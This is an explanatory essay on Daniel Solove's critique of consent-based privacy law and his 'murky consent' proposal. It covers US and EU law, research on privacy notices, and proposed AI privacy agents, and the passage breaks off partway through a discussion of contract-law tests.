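# Daniel Solove's Consent Dilemma: The Critique of Privacy Self-Management and Its Use for AI

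## Privacy self-management and the laws built on it

Daniel Solove is an American law professor at George Washington University who specialises in privacy and technology. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2013), he argued that privacy law leaves people to protect their own data by giving or refusing consent, and that they cannot do this well enough for the consent to mean much. He also argued that the obvious remedy, letting the law decide for them, takes away the freedom consent exists to protect.

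Privacy law governs what information shops, banks, employers and websites may collect about the people they deal with, what they may do with it and whom they may pass it to. Solove calls the usual approach *privacy self-management*. Legislators give people rights, chiefly to learn what an organisation collects and why (notice), to see the records (access) and to consent. Each person then uses those rights to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of every collection, use or disclosure.

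Suppose a supermarket chain wants to sell its customers' purchase histories to a life insurer. Lawmakers could allow or forbid such sales based on whether they do more good than harm. Under self-management, the sale is instead lawful if the chain told its customers about it and they agreed. In a passage that the blog Schneier on Security reprinted in *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent* (2013), Solove writes that this approach "takes refuge in consent" and "attempts to be neutral about substance", meaning about which uses of data are good or bad. In the same passage he calls self-management "a laudable and necessary component" of any system of privacy regulation, but he objects that lawmakers rely on it for far more than it can deliver.

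### From the 1973 principles to the 2012 frameworks

The approach is older than the web. Solove, whose article also came out in a Chilean law journal as *La autogestión de la privacidad y el dilema del consentimiento* (2013), traces it to a 1973 report from the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Government and business were moving their paper files onto computers, and an advisory committee proposed a short code for handling them, which became known as the Fair Information Practices. As Solove lists them, the principles were:

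1. Organisations should be open about the systems of personal records they keep.
2. People have a right to notice of those systems.
3. People have a right to stop an organisation from using their data for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People have a right to correct or amend records about themselves.
5. Whoever holds the data is responsible for preventing its misuse.

None of the principles completely prohibits collecting a particular kind of data or using it in a particular way. The second, third and fourth give individuals rights to exercise, and the first requires the openness they need to exercise them. Only the fifth puts a burden on the record-keeper that does not depend on anything the individual does, and a rather different body of law might have grown out of it. American statutes adopted the principles selectively. The principles also shaped the privacy guidelines issued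 in 1980 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a 2004 framework for the Asia-Pacific region. Solove finds that nearly all the versions permit most forms of collection and use so long as people receive notice and give consent.

In the late 1990s, American websites began to post privacy notices voluntarily, as a form of self-regulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, backed the practice. It told Congress in a 1998 report that a company could give notice by posting a page on its site, and that people could exercise choice by "simply clicking a box on the computer screen". Solove recounts in *Murky Consent* (2024) that the FTC found the vast majority of online businesses had not yet posted even a notice. The agency nevertheless asked for legislation only to protect children.

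From 1998 the FTC enforced privacy notices by treating a broken promise in one as an unfair or deceptive practice under the FTC Act, and it could sue for an injunction. Without this enforcement the notices would have had little effect, since few customers went to court over them and most of those who did lost. But the offence was breaking the promise, so a company that said it would share data widely could do so without deceiving anyone. In 1999 Congress wrote the same method into law with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which requires banks and other financial institutions to give customers a privacy notice and let them opt out of some sharing.

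By 2012 both the FTC and the White House were dissatisfied with the results, and each issued a major new framework. The FTC wanted companies to make their data practices transparent and to let people decide about their data at the relevant time and in the relevant context. The White House proposal centred on a consumer's right to appropriate control over personal data, through clear and simple choices. Solove read both as more privacy self-management. He is right about the parts he cites, which improved the timing and clarity of the choice but left the decision with the individual. In his view, legislators and scholars tend to respond to signs that self-management is failing by calling for more and better self-management.

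### Notice-and-choice and express consent

Privacy laws differ in what they count as consent. Under *notice-and-choice*, the common American approach, an organisation posts a notice, and people count as having consented if they keep dealing with the organisation or do not opt out. Under *express consent*, people must actively agree, such as by ticking a box or pressing a button.

Suppose a customer buys shoes from an online shop. A small link at the bottom of the page leads to a privacy notice, which says the shop passes purchase data to advertisers unless the customer opts out. She never opens the link, but under notice-and-choice she has still consented. In France, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply. If the shop relied on consent for the same sharing, it would have to show her an empty box, and she would consent only by ticking it herself, since a pre-ticked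 box does not count.

The GDPR also requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The organisation must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and the person may withdraw it for future processing. Separate kinds of processing need separate consents.

American law uses both approaches, so the contrast with Europe is not a strict one. Solove points to American statutes that require express consent, including the law on children's online data, which requires parents to agree, and the health-privacy rules for certain disclosures. The federal law on video-rental records has some provisions of each kind. But the American default is to treat silence as consent. For example, telemarketers may call anyone who has not joined the national do-not-call list or told them to stop.

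Consent is also only one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows an organisation to process personal data. It calls them lawful bases. The other five cover processing that is necessary

- to perform a contract with the person,
- to comply with a legal obligation,
- to protect someone's vital interests,
- to carry out a task in the public interest, or
- to pursue the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party.

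A European organisation needs a legal ground before it processes personal data, but that ground need not be consent. A courier who needs an address to deliver a parcel can rely on the contract, and an employer who reports wages to the tax office can rely on the legal obligation. An American organisation may generally process personal data unless a law forbids it.

So a critique of consent applies to less of European law than of American law, and anyone who thinks of the GDPR as a consent statute will overestimate how much of it the critique undermines if Solove is right. The size of the difference is debatable. Fred Cate, a law professor whom Solove cites, thought that EU officials underestimated how much the GDPR's predecessor, the Data Protection Directive, depended on notice and consent.

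### Why consent carries so much weight

Privacy law can rely so heavily on a ticked box or a failure to object because, in ordinary morality, consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this "moral magic" in a 1996 essay, and Solove borrows the phrase. Consent, in Hurd's words, "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". Likewise, a company that logs a phone's movements all day is either stalking the phone's owner or running a service she signed up for, even though the log is identical in both cases.

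American law lets people waive even constitutional rights by consent. They can agree to a police search, or sign away their freedom to talk about an employer's secrets. This reflects the liberal idea that adults should run their own lives. John Stuart Mill, whom Solove quotes, argued that society should not interfere with conduct that affects only the person who engages in it, or that affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

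Mill's adjectives matter because consent obtained by threat or trickery changes nothing morally. Solove counts consent as *meaningful* only if the person is informed, has not been coerced or unduly manipulated, and is capable of assessing the risk, that is, of judging the costs and benefits of consenting.

That last condition is more demanding than it looks. The philosopher Emma Bullock, in a definition that Solove cites, requires that the consenting person be "decisionally competent", and most adults are competent to decide most things. Solove asks whether such an adult can judge what this company, and whoever receives the data from it, might do with the data in years to come. Much of his case depends on this stricter standard. A reader who requires only general competence will count more consent as valid than he does, but must still explain how notices that hardly anyone opens can inform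 people.

When the conditions for valid consent aren't met, consent shouldn't make a company's use of personal data permissible. Solove argues that the law treats the consent as valid anyway, giving companies "power without moral authority". In one respect, this is worse than having no consent rule, because the company can answer any complaint by pointing out that the customer agreed.

### The American state laws in late 2026

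The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so states have passed their own. California passed the first broad consumer privacy law in 2018, and by 2023 about a dozen states had one. There were 20 at the start of 2026 and 24 by June, according to American Legal Blogger's *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States* (2026). The total was unchanged in November, when Jones's *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (2026), a release from a technology industry association, put the year's new enactments at four. Other counts are slightly lower because one widely used tracker leaves out Florida's narrower law, as LexisNexis notes in *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators*.

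Of the four newest state laws, Oklahoma's and Louisiana's take effect on January 1, 2027, Alabama's on May 1, 2027, and Vermont's on January 1, 2028. The law firm Venable, in its *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), judged that they largely follow the framework the earlier states share. Massachusetts may become the twenty-fifth state with such a law. Its House of Representatives voted 146–0 for a bill in June (WBUR, *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill*, 2026), but after the November elections the ACLU of Massachusetts was still urging legislators to complete the legislation, in *Voters rejected Big Tech's agenda. MA lawmakers should too*.

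These laws still rest on notice and opt-out. Solove surveyed them in July for his training company, TeachPrivacy, and *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) reports that "Nearly all laws take the notice-and-choice approach". Companies must disclose what they do, and in most states people may opt out of targeted advertising, profiling and the sale of their data. Most states require opt-in for sensitive data, such as health conditions, biometrics and precise location, though California requires only opt-out. The usual state law therefore combines notice-and-choice for ordinary data with express consent for sensitive data, and both are forms of self-management.

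Many of the statutes also contain a rule of *data minimisation*, which appears to limit companies whatever their customers agree to. How much it limits them depends on how the rule defines necessary data. The SECURE Data Act, a bill that House Republicans introduced in April, has a weak version. A company could collect only what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes it has disclosed, so a company that wants more data can disclose more purposes. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, made this objection at a June hearing, which Roll Call covered in *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). At the same hearing Cliff Bentz, a Republican member, said he often scrolls quickly through privacy policies and clicks "yes". The bill otherwise relies on notice and opt-out, with opt-in for sensitive data,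 and it would override state laws on the matters it covers. It has little chance of passing soon. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, Quinlan (2026) quotes an expert who called the likelihood of a comprehensive federal law before the end of the year "vanishingly small".

Maryland, by contrast, lets a company process personal data only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the product or service the customer requested, unless she consents to more. For sensitive data the processing must be strictly necessary, and TeachPrivacy notes that this rule has no exception for consent. Some other states have made smaller moves in the same direction. Connecticut, Virginia and Oregon have joined Maryland in banning the sale of precise location data, and Connecticut and Maryland also forbid businesses to use personal data to set personalised prices, according to Bloomberg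 Government's *California No Longer Standard-Setter on Privacy* (2026). Lawmakers in these states have stopped being neutral about substance by deciding that certain uses of data are bad and forbidding them even when the customer agrees.

This also limits the customer's choices. A Maryland resident cannot let a fitness app use her health data for anything beyond the service she requested, even if she would gladly agree to it.

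Her case is one side of what Solove calls the consent dilemma. A law that overrides consent denies people the freedom to make their own choices about their data, but a law that relies on consent often leaves them little real control, because their consent is not meaningful.

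## Solove's case that people cannot manage their own privacy

When a customer clicks "agree", or does nothing at all, the law often treats her as having made a decision about her data. Solove's argument that she usually hasn't made one in any sense that matters has four steps:

1. Consent makes a use of data legitimate only if the person can understand that use and weigh its costs and benefits.
2. In practice, most people do neither.
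3. Even a rational, well-informed person could not do it for all the organisations that hold her data.
4. So most consent to data use does not earn the legitimacy the law gives it.

The third step matters most because, if only the second were true, lawmakers could respond with clearer notices and better consumer education. Solove supports the second step with *cognitive* problems, which come from how people make decisions, and the third with *structural* problems, which come from how privacy law sets up those decisions.

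### What people read and understand

In a 2004 survey by George Milne and Mary Culnan, 4.5% of respondents said they always read websites' privacy notices and 14.1% said they often did. Reading rates looked even lower when Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, a law professor, studied what people did with the licence agreements behind the "I agree" boxes on software. They opened the text less than 1% of the time. Displaying it more prominently made little difference, and Solove quotes her conclusion that such agreements "are almost always ignored." Her study covered licence agreements rather than privacy notices, but both put a long text between customers and something they already want.

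Few people opt out, either. One study of American banks found that only 0.5% of customers had used their right to stop some sharing of their data. This figure alone does not rule out that the other 99.5% read the notice and were content, but that is hard to believe given how much people get wrong about the rules. In a 2005 survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues, 64% of respondents did not know that a supermarket may sell records of what they buy, and 75% wrongly took the mere existence of a privacy policy to mean that a website could not share their information with other companies.

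Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested whether better-drafted privacy notices would help. They ran a fake online survey that asked people about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly for research into sexually transmitted diseases. Each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice. Some versions followed all the recommended practices, such as clear titles and concrete examples, and others followed few or none. A control group saw a blank screen.

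The drafting had little or no effect on what people understood or how much they disclosed. The terms were alarming, since the researchers said they would sell the data, give it to insurance companies and not lock it up. Yet respondents were satisfied with the policy, and so was the group that had seen a blank screen, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. Omri Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails, so he and Adam Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before they collected any data, which makes it harder to suspect them of fitting the study to the result.

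Reading a privacy policy carefully does not necessarily help. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans excerpts from Facebook's policy on facial recognition and Google's on scanning email. Some read older, vague wording and others read newer, explicit wording. The University of Chicago Law School reports that both groups took the same view of what they had agreed to, although there was evidence that they had read the excerpts closely.

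The Behavioural Insights Team's *improving consumer comprehension online contractual terms technical report*, commissioned by a British government department, cites more encouraging earlier work, in which presentation did improve comprehension. Good design may well help people who open terms and privacy policies, but the report's estimates of how many do so range from under 1% to roughly 20%, so most people never see it.

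### Why a notice cannot be both simple and complete

Suppose a shop's whole notice reads, "We share your purchases with trusted partners to improve our service." Anyone can understand this, but to judge what might go wrong, a customer would also need to know who the partners are, what other data they hold, how well they protect it, and when the police could demand it. A notice with all this information would be very long and would go out of date whenever the shop changed a partner.

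Solove concludes that there is "no way out". European guidance asks for a middle course, in which a request for consent must at least state who is processing the data, what kinds of data they want and why, and that the person may withdraw consent. Solove objects that this list omits how likely the processing is to harm people, which is what they most need to know.

Some companies use layered notices, which put a one-screen summary on top of the full text. But whoever writes the summary chooses which risks the reader sees, and the full text probably still goes unread. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, has suggested notices that provoke a visceral reaction, like the graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Solove doubts that these would work well for privacy, because most harms from data, unlike cancer and death, are not concrete.

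### The 10% discount

A person who understands a privacy notice still has to decide whether to agree to it. In one of Solove's examples, an online retailer offers a shopper 10% off if she lets it track her activity on its website for personalised advertising. She gets the discount immediately, but any harm would come later, if at all, and she can't quantify it.

People tend to overvalue immediate benefits and underestimate the chance that something bad will happen to them. They also share more when they feel in control, whether or not the control is real. This is a problem for privacy self-management, because a page of privacy settings might encourage people to disclose more.

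The shopper would struggle even without these biases. She isn't planning to look at anything embarrassing today, but she doesn't know what she will look at next year. She also doesn't know what the retailer might infer from it with software, which depends partly on patterns in other customers' data.

Even experts have trouble managing their own privacy. Solove had studied privacy for more than 25 years when he wrote that he could not confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To assess one company properly, he would have to question its engineers, read its contracts with other firms and examine its security, and he has no time to do this for thousands of companies.

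### Too many organisations

Solove compares the privacy-conscious consumer to a student with five or six teachers. Each assigns a reasonable amount of reading for the evening, but the total is far too much.

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take people to read the privacy policies of the sites they visit. The policies of the 75 most popular websites averaged 2,514 words, or about ten minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

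The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, the number Solove repeats, but its results give 244, the figure its inputs produce. Cranor's university uses 244 too, as in Tkacik (2017), *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*. McDonald and Cranor valued the time lost nationwide at $781 billion a year, when online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion.

Policies have grown since, and those of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words in 2018. At the same speed, a policy of that length would take about 16 minutes to read, so reading one from each of 1,000 organisations would take about 264 hours, or more than six 40-hour weeks. That estimate doesn't include the time a person would need to compare companies or use the choices they offer, and it leaves out organisations she has never heard of that hold her data.

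Express consent adds to people's burden because each organisation has to ask for it, and under the GDPR has to ask separately for each purpose. People click "accept" to make the consent banner go away. Solove calls it ironic that "the more that privacy law relies on consent, the less reliable consent becomes".

Legislators can reduce the number of consent requests by making each one broader, but this gives people less control over individual disclosures. The US law on video-rental records used to require consent for each disclosure of what someone had watched. Netflix lobbied for a change, and Congress allowed a single consent to cover everything a person watches for two years. Viewers who give it are no longer asked before sharing a film they would rather keep private.

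### Facts that combine

The customer's next difficulty is *aggregation*. She reveals one harmless fact and later another, and someone combines them to learn a third that she never disclosed.

The best-known case is the American retailer Target. Charles Duhigg reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2012 that its statisticians had identified about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, that together indicated how likely a shopper was to be pregnant. Target could also estimate the due date and time its coupons accordingly. Duhigg told of a father who complained about the baby coupons his teenage daughter was getting, and then learned that she was pregnant. The anecdote is thinly sourced, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a woman who let Target record that she bought lotion had no reason to think this could reveal a pregnancy.

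Solove extends the problem over time. Suppose someone discloses 50,000 facts over ten years without harm. She then discloses one more, as trivial as the rest, and a newly written algorithm combines it with facts from years before to reveal something damaging. None of her decisions was clearly foolish given what she knew. The new fact might equally have helped her, for example by revealing her risk of a deadly disease. Solove claims only that she could not have known which would happen.

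Combining data can also undo anonymity. AOL once released users' search histories without their names, and a reporter identified one user from her searches.

An obvious objection is that people make decisions under uncertainty all the time. Solove replies that they make them badly, and cites psychological research showing that people mispredict what will make them happy. This reply is too broad, since it would equally discredit consent to a marriage or a mortgage. Aggregation gives him a better argument. A patient considering an operation can ask how often it fails, but the shopper has no comparable figure to ask for, because the result depends on data she has not yet produced and on methods that may not exist yet.

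The harms are also hard to add up. Solove compares most privacy violations to bee stings, which are minor individually but can kill by the thousand. A person agrees to each use of her data separately, usually when an organisation first collects it, so she never decides whether to accept the combined harm.

### Costs that fall on other people

Even someone who could weigh every harm and benefit to herself would leave out the effects on other people. Neil Richards, a law professor whom Solove cites, argues that new ideas develop best away from public scrutiny. If so, a society in which most people let companies track their reading may produce fewer new ideas, and people who refused tracking lose out as well. Refusing to share data can also hurt others, because medical research on patients' records helps future patients, who have no say when someone withholds hers.

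Unlike the others, this problem remains even when consent is well informed, because a person's consent covers only the effects on that person. On Mill's principle, the other people affected would have to agree too.

Together, the structural problems make a strong case that better notices can't make self-management work as a general system. The case is weaker for particular decisions. Someone who lets a map app use her location once to find a pharmacy can judge that choice well enough if the app then deletes the data. Solove claims only that *most* consent fails, and he is most convincing where companies keep data, pass it on and combine it.

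### The privacy paradox

In surveys, people say privacy is very important to them, yet they give up personal data for small rewards. This mismatch is called the *privacy paradox*. Some commentators think behaviour is better evidence of what people value, and conclude that people don't care much about privacy and that their consent accurately reflects this.

Solove answered them in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021). A shopper who trades her email address for a coupon shows how she regards one risk in one shop, not how she would feel about her employer reading her medical records. In the article's abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox*, he calls it "a leap in logic" to infer from such choices how much people value privacy in general.

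Some evidence supports him. McDonald and Cranor describe a study of Privacy Finder, a search engine that rated websites' privacy practices. Its users paid more to buy from sites with better ratings. So at least some people act on their stated concern about privacy when learning about a site's practices takes almost no effort.

Solove accepts that some people gladly trade their data for discounts or free services, and for them, not opting out may simply mean they don't mind. But the law provides no way to distinguish them from people who never saw the notice.

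Even people who care about their privacy can have good reason not to read privacy policies. McDonald and Cranor estimated the cost of reading every policy at $3,534 per person a year. In a small pilot study, some internet users thought their only serious risk online was losing up to $50 to credit-card fraud. They were probably wrong, but given that belief, it made sense not to read the policies. Someone who worries about aggregation has little more reason to read a policy, since she can't learn from it what others may infer about her and she can't negotiate its terms.

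Solove agrees that it can be "perfectly rational" not to manage one's privacy. This weakens part of his 2013 account, which listed not reading privacy notices among the cognitive problems. If not reading is often sensible, correcting people's biases won't make them read. But people who skip a notice for a good reason still don't know what it says, so their consent is no better informed.

### Letting software choose

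The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which became a web standard in 2002, was an early attempt to have computers read the privacy policies that are too numerous for people to read. Websites would describe their data practices in code, and a user's software would compare that code with her preferences. This could have spared users most of the reading, but *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) recounts that nobody enforced P3P and few sites adopted it. Do Not Track, a simpler system in which the browser asked every site not to track the user, also failed because sites were free to ignore the request.

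Global Privacy Control also sends sites a simple signal, but its signal has legal force. Californians can use it to opt out of the sale and sharing of their data, and browsers must include it from 2027. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions, and Kochar and colleagues find that compliance is improving slowly.

With this signal, one setting can replace thousands of separate opt-outs, which largely solves the problem of scale for anyone who wants to refuse every sale. It does little for someone who wants to weigh each offer because, as Solove points out, balancing risks against benefits depends on the circumstances and is harder to automate than refusing everything. Opting out of sales also doesn't stop a company from analysing data it collects itself. Target, for example, could look for signs of pregnancy in its own sales records.

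AI systems that can read ordinary policies might do more. In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes one that would learn roughly how much a user cares about privacy, check each site's policy against that, and handle routine consent requests for her. It would refer uncertain or risky cases to her, let her review its reasons, and suggest another site if even minimal consent looked dangerous.

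Such an agent could spare users most of the reading and much of the clicking, but it would still depend on what companies choose to disclose. When a policy is vague, the agent can only return the question to the user, who is no better placed to answer it. It is also unclear how far consent given by an agent would meet the GDPR's conditions, so Freiberger presents the agent as a decision aid and not a legal proxy. Nobody has settled who would be responsible for the agent's mistakes, or how to stop companies from influencing it. The agent would also need a revealing profile of its user, which Freiberger wants to keep on the user's own device.

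AI agents that book trips or do research for people create more decisions of this kind, because they pass data to other agents and services that the user may never hear of. Kochar and colleagues would not let these agents state the user's privacy preferences for her. By default, an agent could use her data only as needed for her task, and it would need her explicit permission for anything more. Each message to other agents would include her preferences.

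They built eight prototypes to test this. In one, a user got the same travel itinerary whether or not the system kept her data. In another, an agent researched a phone for a user across eight publishers' sites. Publishers that honoured the user's preference stopped logging the agent's visits, but the AI provider's log hardly changed. When an agent runs on a company's servers, the user has to trust the company to delete data as promised.

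Existing products are some way from this default. In October 2026 Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation for 30 AI products. Only 14 of the 29 to which the question applied let users opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising, and only 6 of the 30 let users refuse review by human staff. The researchers also warn that too many new controls could repeat the experience of cookie banners. Their default would avoid much of that by leaving people fewer decisions. But someone would still have to decide what data a task requires, and companies have an incentive to define those requirements broadly.

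## The choice between consent and paternalism, and Solove's proposal of murky consent

If people can't manage their own data, lawmakers could decide for them which uses to allow. Some scholars favour this for at least some uses. Solove discusses Anita Allen, who argues that privacy is so basic to a free society that the law should sometimes impose it on people who would give it up. Restricting people's choices for their own good is *paternalism*, and Solove concedes that the failures of consent lend it support. He still thinks the law should leave most of these choices to individuals.

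### Why the law should not simply decide

His main reason is that the right choice is often unclear. He imagines a woman with bulimia who wants to write publicly about her illness. Employers might read her posts and turn her down for jobs. But she finds the writing cathartic, it helps other sufferers, and it might start her career as an author. A law that stopped her would limit her freedom in the name of protecting it. Other people enjoy targeted marketing and want companies to track them, and Solove does not think they are foolish.

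The woman with bulimia is a weak example, because a law restricting what companies do with data would still let her publish her own story. The shopper who wants companies to profile her is a better example, since a ban on profiling would take away something she values.

Data use can also benefit other people, as it does in medical research. Advertising based on personal data funds much of the free material online, and that business would collapse if enough people refused to share their data. Solove admits that most users don't fully realise they are exchanging their data for this material, but he expects many would still find a ban on the exchange too paternalistic.

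Outside of privacy, the law generally overrides consent only when the harm clearly outweighs the benefit. Adults may smoke, drink, play football and work as coal miners or firefighters, and courts enforce many lopsided contracts. Solove sees no reason to treat giving up privacy more strictly than these.

In *Murky Consent*, Solove added a practical objection. Nearly all consent to data use is flawed in some way, so a law that overrode every flawed consent would have to micromanage nearly every collection, use and disclosure. He doubts that anyone could write rules for so many situations, especially when the technology keeps changing. This is a good argument against replacing consent altogether, but not against banning a few uses, as some states have done with the sale of precise location data.

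In a footnote, Solove concedes that people may already have so little real autonomy over their data that stricter law would not take much of it away. He would still keep some room for choice.

### The four proposals of 2013

Solove would also keep privacy notices, partly for their effect on the companies that write them. Before they could write theirs, many American banks had to investigate, often for the first time, where their customers' data went. But he wanted the law to rely much less on self-management, and he made four proposals for reducing that reliance.

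Solove first asked for a coherent approach to consent that takes account of research on how people make decisions. The law mostly treats consent as either present or absent, and the standard for valid consent varies widely between areas of law. He wanted lawmakers to settle, for instance, when one side knows so much more than the other that the deal becomes coercive. He also saw promise in *nudges*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for arranging choices so that people predictably behave differently while every option stays open. For example, an app can keep location sharing off until the user turns it on.

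He also proposed selective self-management. People choose freely among foods and cars without becoming experts on milk or engines, because they trust that the products on sale are reasonably safe. Solove thinks they want something similar for their data. Someone might adjust her social media settings carefully but never look at another site's privacy policy, and the law should protect her on both sites.

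Solove also wanted the law to assess new uses of data when companies propose them, perhaps through an agency, instead of relying on what people agreed to when a company first collected the data. Depending on the use, the law could ban it, limit it, require fresh consent or allow it.

Finally, Solove called for "more substantive privacy rules", as he put it in his own summary of the article. His model is the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and other business dealings in the United States. Many of its rules apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Privacy law could set similar defaults, and a company that departed from them would stand out. The law could also make some defaults harder to waive than others and reserve outright bans for extreme cases.

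Solove's proposal on timing is hard to reconcile with his worry about micromanagement. An agency that reviewed every new use of data would be attempting much of what he says regulators can't do, so it would probably have to review only broad classes of use, or the riskiest ones. His call for a coherent approach to consent was little more than a request for a theory, which he supplied eleven years later.

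### Why better opt-in can make matters worse

Reformers usually propose replacing opt-out with express consent. Solove was once optimistic about this, but by 2013 he expected it to fail. Companies can get people to opt in by making agreement a condition of the service. Apple's iTunes agreement often ran to more than fifty screens on an iPhone, and anyone who wanted apps from the store had to accept it. A company that must ask for consent may also ask for more data and describe future uses vaguely so that it never has to ask again.

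Solove also suggested in 2013 that opt-in may embolden companies, and he developed the argument in *Murky Consent*. His example is the banner that asks website visitors to accept cookies, the small files that sites store in a browser, often to track people. Solove argues that people clicked to get rid of the banner and understood no more than before, although the GDPR seemed to have succeeded because more people learned about cookies and more accepted them. The company running the website now had a record of their express consent and might feel entitled to do more with their data. Under notice-and-choice, nobody really believes that silence means agreement, so a sensible company is more careful.

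He makes a similar point about websites that are free because they sell their users' data. If these sites openly described the data as payment, users would understand the deal better, but companies might use the data more aggressively because they had bought it.

This is a prediction about how companies behave, and the cookie example only partly supports it. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, the computer scientists Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) observe that users do opt out when banners let them reject all tracking, and that advertising companies now face lower consent rates. An easy "reject" button can therefore reduce tracking even if nobody reads the banner. Solove's criticism applies best to banners that make refusal difficult.

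### A weak licence with four duties

To resolve the dilemma, Solove proposes limiting what consent permits instead of trying to make it genuine. He introduces a category between consent and non-consent called *murky consent*, which gives a company a weak licence to use someone's data. The company may use only the data its purpose requires, and only for as long as that purpose requires it. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and the consent is invalid if the company breaches any of four duties. Solove thinks clear consent is sometimes possible, but that most consent to data use is murky.

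The supermarket chain that wants to sell its customers' purchase histories to a life insurer would find the sale much harder to justify under Solove's duties than under self-management.

The chain would first have a duty to obtain consent appropriately. Consent obtained by trickery is never valid, and higher risks require more demanding methods. A posted notice may be enough for a low-risk use, but riskier uses need opt-in, and the riskiest need pop-up warnings or steps that slow people down. A sale to an insurer seems risky enough that a link at the bottom of the chain's website wouldn't be enough.

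The chain would also have a duty to avoid thwarting reasonable expectations. Shoppers don't expect a life insurer to see their groceries, so the chain couldn't make the sale acceptable by adding a sentence to its privacy notice. A company couldn't make AI training acceptable that way either. The chain would need actual consent, which Solove expects to be difficult to get, or another legal ground. He cites a study led by Nathaniel Good in which people often regretted accepting online terms once they were told what they had agreed to.

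Under the duty of loyalty, the chain must put its customers' interests before its own, much as a trustee must for a beneficiary. It would struggle to show that a sale that could raise their premiums meets this duty. Solove's own example is a clause that makes customers take disputes to private arbitration and give up the right to sue. He would treat it as invalid unless arbitration left their rights and power undiminished.

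The remaining duty is to avoid unreasonable risk. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on its benefit as well as its danger. A person can consent to work as a firefighter but not to the risk of flammable products, and can buy unhealthy food but not tainted food. Harm to society also matters. Solove quotes Margaret Jane Radin, a legal scholar, who warns that if enough consumer disputes go to secret arbitration, courts will in practice stop producing precedents for them.

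He compares this with how the United States regulates drugs and vehicles. The Food and Drug Administration approves a drug only if its benefits outweigh its known risks, and people then choose among the approved drugs, including some with serious side effects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration enforces minimum standards for vehicles, but buyers can still choose a less safe car or even a motorcycle. In both cases, people can choose without having to work out for themselves whether a product is basically safe.

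The comparison makes a good case for protections that nobody can waive. But a drug company learns whether its drug is approved before it starts selling, and a carmaker can read the standards it has to meet. Under murky consent, a company would have neither advantage.

### Does consent still do any work?

Two objections follow from the way the duties operate, although neither comes from a published critic.

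The first is that consent no longer makes a difference, because the duties seem to settle whether a use of data is allowed. If people would expect the use, it serves their interests and its risks are reasonable, a regulator would have little reason to forbid it even if nobody had consented. A use that fails any of these conditions isn't allowed even with consent.

Consent's one remaining function is to let a person refuse a use that passes every test, or agree and later withdraw. For low-risk uses, where silence counts as agreement, this veto is nearly all that is left of consent. The arrangement resembles the GDPR's legitimate-interests ground, under which a company doesn't need consent but must weigh its interests against the person's, and the person may object.

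Solove's proposal also brings back some paternalism. He denies that he wants "to invoke the nanny state through the backdoor", and says the law should block unreasonable risks but leave people free to make choices that are merely disadvantageous, noting that reasonable people play lotteries. But he also says that murky consent should be invalid if it is "a bad deal for people", and the average lottery ticket would fail that test.

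The duty about expectations causes a similar problem. Solove argued against paternalism partly because people weigh costs and benefits differently, yet this duty holds companies to common social norms, whatever a particular customer wants. A shopper who would gladly let the supermarket sell her records to an insurer can do so only if her consent is clear enough to count as actual consent, which he thinks is rare. Murky consent therefore protects her freedom to refuse much better than her freedom to accept. That may be a good tradeoff, given how little most people know when they accept, but it is still partly paternalistic.

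The second objection is that the proposal is unfair to companies, which can't be sure in advance that the consent they hold is valid. Solove intends this uncertainty. He thinks using data under a murky licence should be "like walking a minefield", because companies that put people at risk should bear some risk themselves. He expects them to ask for precise rules, but says reasonableness is best worked out case by case. He also warns that companies can defeat the purpose of any rule by complying mechanically. In exchange for the uncertainty, they would no longer have to constantly ask for express consent.

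Companies are already subject to open-ended standards, such as the duty of reasonable care in negligence law, so uncertainty alone doesn't make the proposal unfair. But fear of an unpredictable penalty could stop useful uses of data along with harmful ones, particularly in small companies without privacy lawyers. Solove made the same criticism of expensive opt-in rules in 2013. The uncertainty would shrink as regulators decided more cases, which would be fairer to companies but would also reduce the fear that Solove relies on to keep them careful.

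### Whether contract law can help

One way to make the duties more predictable is to borrow tests that courts already use. In *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (2024), an invited response to Solove's article, the law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy looks to cases about online terms and conditions. Courts disagree about these. Some assume that anyone who clicks a registration button knows she is accepting the terms behind a link. Others examine what the customer actually saw. Elvy favours a test from *Berkson v. Gogo*, a 2015 case about terms of use that included mandatory arbitration. Adapted to privacy, it would ask:

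1. Did the user know that by using the site she was accepting its privacy policy?
2. Was the policy easy to find?
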